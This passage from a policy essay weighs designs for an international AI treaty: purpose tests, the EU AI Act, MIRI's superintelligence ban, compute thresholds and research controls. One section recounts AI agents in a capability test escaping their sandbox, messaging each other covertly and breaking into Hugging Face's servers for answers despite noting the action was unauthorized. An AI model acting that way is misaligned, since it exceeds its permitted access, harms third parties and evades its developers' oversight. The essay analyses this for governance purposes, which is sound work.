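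A purpose test mostly fails to settle the case of a general-purpose model licensed to a defence ministry. The ministry can justify having the model by using it to translate manuals and run the payroll. Whether it may use the model for anything else depends on the meaning of "protective". The word is fairly narrow in the BWC because the parties have given up disease as a weapon, and the main military purpose left is protection against it. No state has given up AI in war, so a ministry could call an air defence system protective, or a missile meant to deter an attack, or an operation to disable an attacker's computers. Disputes over "protective" AI could therefore extend to nearly everything an army does with it, whereas the disputes over biodefence concerned a few projects at the edge of the permitted category.

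Drafters could limit the word to protection against hostile AI systems, which would be closer to the BWC. The ministry would then have to justify all its remaining work some other way, and even a program that routes ambulances on a battlefield is hard to describe as peaceful.

The second clause also helps little because the word "such" is ambiguous. If "such models" means only those that fail the first clause, the second clause never covers a general-purpose model, and the ministry may build one into a drone. If it means any AI model, the second clause forbids every system designed for use in armed conflict, including the ambulance program. The BWC's wording has the same ambiguity, but it causes little trouble because putting a pathogen in a weapon has no peaceful purpose.

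The fourth case is a laboratory that trains a model to misbehave. For example, researchers might train a model to deceive its users, then check whether their tests expose the deception and whether further training removes it. The clause permits this work as both scientific and protective, comparable to keeping live anthrax to test a vaccine.

A vaccine laboratory can show good faith by keeping a few vials of a pathogen instead of a tank. An AI laboratory has no real equivalent. The closest may be the number of chips running the model at once, but chips can switch tasks within minutes, so inspectors who arrived later could not measure it. They would have to rely on other facts, such as how capable the model is, whether it can reach the internet and whether the laboratory publishes what it learns. An army that wanted to plant a deceptive model in an enemy's network could run much the same experiments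 as the laboratory and describe them the same way.

The last case is a commercial frontier training run. A company trains the most capable model it can and sells access to people who want help with writing, programming or research. The purpose is genuinely commercial, so the clause permits the run, however large it is and whatever the resulting model can do. The clause would prohibit a run that a state ordered solely for attacking others, but few states would need one, since their armed forces could license the commercial model afterwards. Permitting commercial frontier runs is the clause's most serious failure, because many advocates of a treaty want to limit frontier training above all.

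A defender of the clause could answer that "justification" means more than a good motive. On this view, no peaceful purpose could justify a model that its developer cannot control, because the risk is too great. The wording could support that reading, but the parties would then have to agree on how likely a loss of control is, and experts have not agreed on that. This reading would also turn the clause into a safety test, which would be better stated explicitly in the treaty.

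### What the test does well

Under a purpose test, the vaccine company and the bank would not need a licence or face a limit on computing power. Most AI work resembles theirs, so the test would cost the civilian economy very little.

The clause also contains no number or named technique that could go out of date, so a model trained by a method not yet invented would still need a justification. Bijl and colleagues call the BWC's definition future-proof for the same reason. The advantage should matter more for AI, because its methods change faster than those of biology.

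A purpose test can also cover small systems. Suppose a military unit trains a small model on the control software of a neighbouring country's power stations and cannot name a defensive use for it. The unit would breach the treaty as soon as training began, before any attack, even though the model might be far too small for a limit on training compute to apply.

### The breach of Hugging Face

These advantages concern the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, but loss of control requires no hostile purpose. The best-documented example so far is the break-in at Hugging Face. The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer.

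On any ordinary reading, OpenAI's test had a protective purpose. The company was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they would need. It ran the test with reduced safeguards to see the models' full ability. It never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The test had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they found a way to leave one another messages on an internal software service, used it to reach the internet, and began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. Between 9 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens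 of its servers and obtained some private data. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Nobody had told the agents to do this, and there is no sign that they aimed to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee reported in the company's published findings that whenever an agent gave the cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they carried on because the published version of the test also checks how a model found the answer. OpenAI's internal version did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

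Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding the task. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but served the goal. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI would not have breached the illustrative clause at any stage. It had a protective reason to hold the model, run the test and reduce its safeguards. The clause depends on the purposes of whoever holds the model, and OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, so the break-in would not be a breach even if it could be called hostile.

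OpenAI can more fairly be accused of carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how serious this was, and testing resumed. The company blamed a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers want) as much as a failure of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, but a purpose test covers neither kind of failure.

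The INTENT framework can score a careless but honest laboratory worse than a disciplined weapons programme. It would suit loss of control better than the danger it was meant for, because with loss of control the careless laboratory is itself the danger. An assessor who found poor containment and warnings that had been ignored would have found the actual problem, without having to infer intent.

The July breach was limited. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, so the episode is weak evidence about whether humans could permanently lose control of a more capable system. But AI systems still attacked another company while everyone responsible for them had a peaceful purpose, so a treaty that forbids only hostile purposes would not have applied.

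### Purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already sorts AI partly by purpose. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including the use of manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company cannot escape the ban merely by showing that it meant no harm.

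The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, combines a purpose test with a duty of care. It adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A user breaks the law only by using a system to generate such material. A supplier breaks it if the system is intended to generate such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. Developers may still build the general ability to generate images.

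Where national law allows it, the regulation also lets testers try to make a system produce child sexual abuse material to check whether the system complies with the ban. A treaty could similarly protect the laboratory with the misbehaving model by allowing a forbidden type of system specifically for testing defences against it.

The illustrative clause could be repaired by adapting the rule for suppliers. A treaty could forbid developers from running a model if hostile use or escape from control is reasonably foreseeable and their precautions do not reliably prevent it. That would probably have covered the July tests, because in May OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

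The repair would still have two weaknesses. The EU treats precautions as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. That standard is workable for image generators because a supplier can correct a failure after somebody reports it. For a system that might escape control, the best available precautions may not be good enough, and the developer may have no chance to correct them. The EU rule also applies to suppliers only when they put a system on the market or into service, which is too late for a research model that escapes during testing.

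The Act's exclusions also depend on purpose. It does not apply to systems that developers build and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reads this exception as narrow. "Sole purpose" is stricter than the BWC's "justification". A laboratory that studied a misbehaving model and also used it to improve a commercial product might not qualify. The Act separately exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market or enters service, so much of a developer's riskiest work may fall outside the Act in any case.

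Military AI is also outside the Act. The exclusion covers systems insofar as suppliers or users employ them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the exception does not cover. According to *Recital 24*, the exclusion applies with or without modification of the system for military use. The Act can therefore cover a licensed model when a hospital uses it but not when a defence ministry uses the same model.

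The Council of Europe's convention on AI follows a similar pattern. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention still covers dual-use systems to the extent that their intended use is unrelated to protecting national security. It excludes national defence altogether, in line with the Council of Europe's founding statute.

According to the European Commission's (2025) summary, the convention does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The July tests might have lost such an exemption, because agents obtained another company's private data and privacy is a human right. A rule based on effects can therefore cover an accident during work that a purpose test would permit.

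Both European laws identify military purposes in order to exclude them from their scope. The EU justifies this partly on the ground that public international law governs defence policy. The drafters of a treaty on AI weapons could not leave the matter to international law, because they would be writing that law themselves.

### An object ban on superintelligence

The alternative to judging purposes is to ban the technology itself. Article I of MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that no party may "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence by any means. The ban would apply equally to a company that hoped to cure cancer and an army that hoped to win a war. This answers the objection about hostile purpose, because the developer's motives no longer matter.

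The ban still has to define what it prohibits, and the draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This differs from the usual technical definition, since a system might meet it while being worse than people at some tasks. It is also hard to apply, because the only conclusive proof that a system could destroy humanity would be that it had done so.

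For this reason Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and states that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. On its own, the phrase is no clearer than "peaceful purposes" and may be less clear. A faster chip or a better training method might advance towards superintelligence, but whether it does so materially depends on how superintelligence would be built, and nobody has built it yet. Someone who believes that language models will never lead to superintelligence could argue in good faith that even the largest training run does not advance towards it. A justification for peaceful purposes at least concerns facts that the holder knows, such as who its customers are and what they buy.

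The draft gets most of its clarity from the words that follow, "as described in this Treaty". Later articles list the forbidden activities, including any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example would be sixty times that limit. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is also assumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so officials would not have to prove it. IAEA safeguards are based on a comparable assumption, that a state has already prepared every other part of a bomb.

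The phrase "materially advance toward" adds nothing if Article I covers only what the later articles describe, because the numbers and lists in those articles would alone determine what is prohibited. If Article I covers more, governments will argue over the phrase much as they have argued over "manufacture" in the NPT. The draft leaves some room for this broader reading, because the international agency it would create could elaborate and modify the list of dangerous activities. The narrower reading would be safer, since researchers could look up what was forbidden before they began.

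The exceptions also depend on purpose. The agency's executive council could, by a two-thirds vote, allow larger training runs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, provided that the director-general considered them safe. A vaccine company that needed an exceptionally large model would therefore have to explain what it was for, as it would under the illustrative clause, but it would have to persuade the agency before training began. Under a purpose test, the company could start work and justify it later if anyone challenged it.

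The object ban has little effect on the defence ministry. A model that stayed within the training limits could still choose targets or help an army break into a power grid, and Article I would not forbid either use.

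## Limits on training compute

Several draft treaties forbid or regulate training AI models above a set number of FLOP. They limit training compute because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, and because AI has no material that inspectors could weigh as they weigh plutonium. MIRI's draft is the most detailed.

### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's full proposal, with draft articles and a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think might take decades. They accept that experts disagree about the danger, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

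The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the rules. The limits on training would bind every party, including the United States and China. But these two countries would control the rules, at least at first, so de Gaulle's complaint about great-power monopolies would still partly apply.

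Besides limiting training, the agreement would put large groups of chips under monitoring and ban some research. People could keep using existing models. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, parties could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks. A party could leave only after twelve months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary*, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. This notice period improves on the NPT's three months in principle, though a state determined to leave might not cooperate.

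Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has major drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They propose building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure.

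They argue against waiting to stop development later, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and once one exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. They also consider the objection that a state could leave the agreement and quickly resume using its chips to develop superintelligence. Destroying all AI chips might make this take a decade or more, but would also end the benefits of current AI.

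The monitoring might also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could give perhaps one to ten people control of superintelligence. Only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon will find this persuasive. Anyone who doubts that would see little benefit in exchange for new powers to watch data centres and researchers.

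### The thresholds and the arithmetic

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted. Between these limits, a developer must report the run in advance, submit its code and compute estimate, and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They check that it uses only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP would therefore normally need the consent of two foreign governments.

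The version of *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, is milder than the full proposal. It treats 30 days without a response from the agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. It also lets a two-thirds majority of the council allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology. In the full proposal, the technical body decides on these exceptions, and either leading power can veto them.

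A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments cannot recall the ones that people have downloaded, but they could try to stop large modifications.

The time a run takes follows from a simple division:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

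Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the maximum. To reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, one chip would then need 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, which is about 29,000 days, or 79 years. A thousand chips would need 29 days.

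Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, and training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Training compute | Example | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | monitoring begins in the MIRI draft | 18 days | 7 hours |
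| 10²⁴ FLOP | ban begins in the MIRI draft | 5 years | 29 days |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 years | 116 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | threshold in the EU AI Act | 50 years | 289 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | passed by the largest runs | 495 years | 8 years |

The largest cluster an owner could keep outside monitored facilities is sixteen H100s. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which gives about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. At that rate, sixteen chips need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone cheating with an unmonitored cluster could cross the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Developers could not lower their compute count by switching to 8-bit numbers, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full.

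Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's compute threshold well below the frontier, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and better training methods could reduce that amount. States have accepted numerical caps of this kind before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

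### Other compute thresholds

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) also set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. His draft covers civilian and military systems alike, and it forbids states to permit the development, possession or use of any model above the cap. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have forced the company to withdraw it. Today it would outlaw dozens of models, including some that people have copied all over the world. MIRI's exemption for existing models is more practical, but it would also let people keep using any model that developers build before the agreement takes effect.

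Besides limiting training compute, Miotti's draft bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need. It measures compute in operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now mostly use numbers with fewer bits, so the parties would need a rule for converting between the two.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the compute thresholds in several proposals. The lowest thresholds range from Miotti's 10²¹ FLOP to the campaign group PauseAI's 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. One plan would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The thresholds differ partly because some trigger a ban and others only oversight. They also depend heavily on how cautious their proposers are, since nobody has measured how much training compute makes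 a model dangerous.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits above a compute threshold rather than a ban. The treaty would not specify the threshold; national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise it. They would test models above the threshold during development, and accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from misuse or loss of control, governments would have to pause the model's development. The same rules would apply to an international laboratory.

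This would let most large training runs continue, so governments might find it easier to accept. But it depends on tests that may not be good enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, yet their treaty requires the institutes to be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". If the institutes applied that strictly, they might never approve a frontier model, and the treaty would work like a ban. If they accepted weaker evidence, the treaty might add little to the voluntary tests that companies already undergo. Either way, the United States and China would have to trust each other's testers.

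The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce serious risks, among other things, but may still train and sell the model. The European Commission can change this threshold without passing a new law when methods or hardware improve.

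*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating its compute threshold by April 2026. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update because the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and tens of models were about to pass it. The EU's problem is partly the opposite of the one a treaty would face. As training budgets grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional, so a regulator interested only in frontier models has reason to raise it. A treaty meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to lower its threshold, because developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute.

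### How efficiency weakens a threshold

Suppose that methods improve so that each year a developer needs only 1/r of the compute to reach the same capability. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP then becomes possible with 10²⁴ after

12 × ln 10 ÷ ln r months.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | From 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
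| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

The last column shows how long it would be before a developer could reproduce, without telling anyone, a model that today is at the limit of what the MIRI draft allows.

Scher and colleagues use the factor of 3, which comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At those rates, a tenfold reduction in compute takes about 28 months, with a range of 15 months to four years.

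The factor of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability scale, and then fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimates are 0.168 for k and a rise in b of about 0.297 a year among leading models. A developer can therefore keep capability constant while cutting compute by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

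The weak point is k, the factor by which a threshold weakens each year, because the only data for estimating it came from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Two of the families imply values of 4 and 5, and the third implies 20. The full range runs from 1, at which a threshold would not weaken, to 50, at which it would weaken tenfold in seven months.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rate. It uses the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This is the right kind of rate for a treaty, since the worry is that others will catch up with a dangerous model using little compute. The estimate is also more recent than the factor of 3 and includes post-training, the further training after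 a model's main run. But it is probably too high. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests, or trained them on text that contains the answers. Many later models also do more computation at inference, so some of the apparent reduction is compute moved from training to use.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three other estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given capability to halve, which are about 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one is Dario Amodei's guess and another is based on the falling price of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but adds that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that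 most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a treaty that restricted only research on algorithms would leave much of the problem in place.

Progress may also come in jumps, so a compute threshold could hold for years and then fail within months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The same paper finds that the compute savings depend on scale. Over a decade, they may have been only twentyfold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for large models, so the rates above may exaggerate how fast very small runs become dangerous.

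All these rates also come from years in which companies could experiment at ever larger scale. A treaty that stopped large runs would probably slow the gains, though nobody knows by how much. For a drafter, the safest assumption still seems to be that efficiency improves several times over each year. At that rate, a model that takes a threshold's worth of compute to train today would take a tenth of that in perhaps one or two years.

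### Computation after training

A limit on training compute does not restrict how much computation people use to run a finished model. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such methods improve a model's capabilities after training. A developer bound by the limit could make up some of the lost capability by using more computation for each answer. This is expensive if millions of people use the model, but it is less of an obstacle for an army or a criminal group with one important task.

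The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models, not training them. OpenAI's leading models almost certainly took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so MIRI's ban would have prevented the incident if it had been in force before the company built them. If the ban had come into force afterwards, it would not have restricted the test.

Training and inference are also hard to separate when counting compute. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should include computation after the main training run. The MIRI draft counts any process that adjusts a model's weights, including later fine-tuning. But a developer can have a large model write millions of worked answers and then train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's training compute leaves out most of the computation used to produce it, which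 is why Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their estimate. Since the MIRI draft lets existing large models stay in use, developers could use them for distillation. Inspectors might notice distillation in a monitored run because they can see the training data, but nobody would check a run below 10²² FLOP.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement relies on large training runs remaining necessary, and that early signs suggest this may be changing. In August 2025, they thought that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so this judgement needs checking before a treaty relies on it.

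### Chips and fissile material

Scher and colleagues compare monitoring chips to IAEA safeguards. The comparison works best for production. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large plants that few countries have, and even fewer companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China is building its own supply chain, but a country starting from nothing would find it very hard to do so in secret.

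A data centre with 100,000 chips is also hard to hide because it draws so much power, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Yet 1,000 chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and 100 chips can do it in under ten months, so a data centre small enough that it might escape detection could still reach the cap.

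Chips differ from fissile material in other ways that matter more:

- A bomb contains its plutonium, so a state that gives up the plutonium gives up the bomb. Seizing the chips that trained a model leaves every copy of the model in place.
- The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg however long a state keeps it. Compute is chips multiplied by time, so a small stock can eventually do the work of a large one, and inspectors have to know what the chips have been doing as well as where they are.
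- The amount of plutonium needed for a weapon does not fall severalfold every year.
- Hardly anyone outside government and the nuclear industry owns fissile material, but an H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI.

AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands, so controls on new chip production would gradually cover most of the world's stock. This helps inspectors, but it is too slow to rely on alone, because someone could first train a dangerous model on the chips already in use.

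### Can the thresholds be revised?

In an article for CEPA, James Lewis argues that calls for an international AI agreement are premature. He thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to write "durable thresholds" like those in the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which exporting governments restrict missiles by payload and range. Those limits will mean the same in ten years because they describe what a missile can do. Training compute measures only how much computation went into a model, and the efficiency estimates suggest that the capability a given amount produces changes within a year or two.

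Lewis adds that in talks on conventional arms, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Countries negotiating a compute cap face the same temptation. A cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would have restricted GPT-4 and its American successors but not DeepSeek-R1, while MIRI's cap would have stopped them all. Any later change to the cap would give each side another chance to seek an advantage.

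Supporters of compute limits reply that a threshold can be useful without being durable, as long as someone can revise it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly give new models a broad set of tests and adjust the limit when one matches earlier performance with less compute. If a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP equalled one that had taken 10²⁴, the panel could halve the limit. The tests would only have to compare new models with old ones, which is much easier than identifying every danger.

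Miotti's draft provides for a review at least once a year. That might be enough if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, but not if it falls sixtyfold. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. Elsewhere, governments left the technical annexes to the IAEA's Additional Protocol unrevised for a quarter of a century, and the European Commission was slow to commit to updating a threshold it can change by itself.

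Revising the cap also has a practical limit. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP today would have to fall to about 3 × 10²² FLOP after two years to give the same protection. Sixteen unmonitored chips could exceed that in less than two months, so the parties would have to monitor smaller clusters too. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and do not think anyone should.

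Lewis is probably right that no compute threshold will last, but this is a stronger objection to some treaties than to others. A threshold that worked for three or four years could still be worth having if governments wanted time to improve their tests and inspections. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, which a compute threshold cannot provide unless the parties also restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training.

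## Bans on lines of research

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as cap training compute, because better methods would weaken any such cap. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

They are especially concerned about sudden advances like the transformer, because officials might get no warning. They expect that more such methods remain to be discovered, since people learn from far less data than AI models do. Someone might also build a capable system without deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that today's frontier models depend on. Such a system might need so little computation that no cap would apply to it.

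The main purpose of restricting research on chips would be to protect inspections. A data centre with more efficient chips would use less power and so be easier to hide, and a new way of making chips could let a state produce them outside the few factories that inspectors can watch.

### What MIRI's draft would restrict

The research article exists in two versions. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* restricts five kinds of work:

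- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, if they would raise capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
- training methods that spread the work over many sites, or that suit consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in making AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division in the treaty's agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research would be legal, but governments would monitor it and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research anywhere in their jurisdiction. The article does not say which activities belong in which class, so when the treaty took effect, a researcher with a better training method would not know whether the work was controlled or banned.

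The treaty would also forbid parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues explain that developers could otherwise evade the ban by splitting a project across countries. For example, a company in one country might hire an engineer in another to operate chips in a third. Under this rule, each government would have to stop the part within its own jurisdiction. The BWC, by contrast, does not mention research.

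MIRI's full proposal, which Scher and colleagues also published in conference proceedings in July 2026, is narrower and has four categories. A training method is restricted only if it would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. Decentralised training is restricted if it would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or if its designers optimised it to evade the compute thresholds. Approaches other than machine learning no longer have their own category, but the article still applies to them if they would materially advance towards superintelligence. The two categories on chips are unchanged. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

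The full proposal is unclear about inference. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. Yet according to the commentary on Article VIII, the ban should cover advances in the algorithms used at inference. It is hard to tell whether the draft would restrict, for example, a new way of organising many copies of an existing model into a team that solves much harder problems.

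### Sorting five projects

| Project | Website version | Full proposal |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training method | restricted | restricted if the saving is dramatic |
| Interpretability tool | not listed | not listed |
| Decentralised training | restricted | restricted if it would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or evades the thresholds |
| More efficient AI chip | restricted | restricted |
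| Medical-imaging network | not listed | expressly permitted |

Suppose a university team finds a training method that cuts the compute needed to train any language model by a fifth. The website version restricts the method because it makes development more efficient. Under the full proposal, the team could probably continue, since a fifth is hardly a dramatic reduction. But if ten teams each found such a method and the savings multiplied, a developer would need only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the original compute. The full proposal could therefore permit a ninefold reduction made up of smaller ones.

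Neither version lists interpretability tools, which help researchers see how a model reaches its answers. If such a tool showed that large parts of a model were unnecessary, and developers used this finding to train cheaper models, the division would have to decide whether to restrict the tool, the finding or only the finding's use in training.

Decentralised training has innocent uses. Several hospitals might train a diagnostic model together without sharing patient records, each training on its own data and exchanging only the changes to the weights. The website version restricts this method whatever its purpose. Under the full proposal, whether the method is restricted depends partly on whether it would also work for very large models, which the hospitals have no reason to find out.

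Neither draft exempts small chips, so the wording of both would cover a company that designed a low-power AI chip for hearing aids. The company could argue that the full proposal covers only research that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, but that proposal lists more efficient AI chips as an example of such research.

The medical-imaging network would usually be the easiest case, but methods from one field often spread to others. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The team was working on image recognition, but nearly every large language model now uses the same kind of connection between its layers. An official reviewing the project in 2015 could reasonably have approved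 it as a specific application.

### What earlier research controls achieved

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" because governments have restricted other research before. The restrictions he cites are real, but their record is mixed.

The broadest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made data on manufacturing atomic weapons and producing fissionable material secret unless a government commission released them. People call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress amended the law in 1954 so that private companies could receive some of the data and build a civilian nuclear industry.

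The born-secret rule reached court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed another amateur's account of the design, so the government dropped the case and the magazine published its article. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

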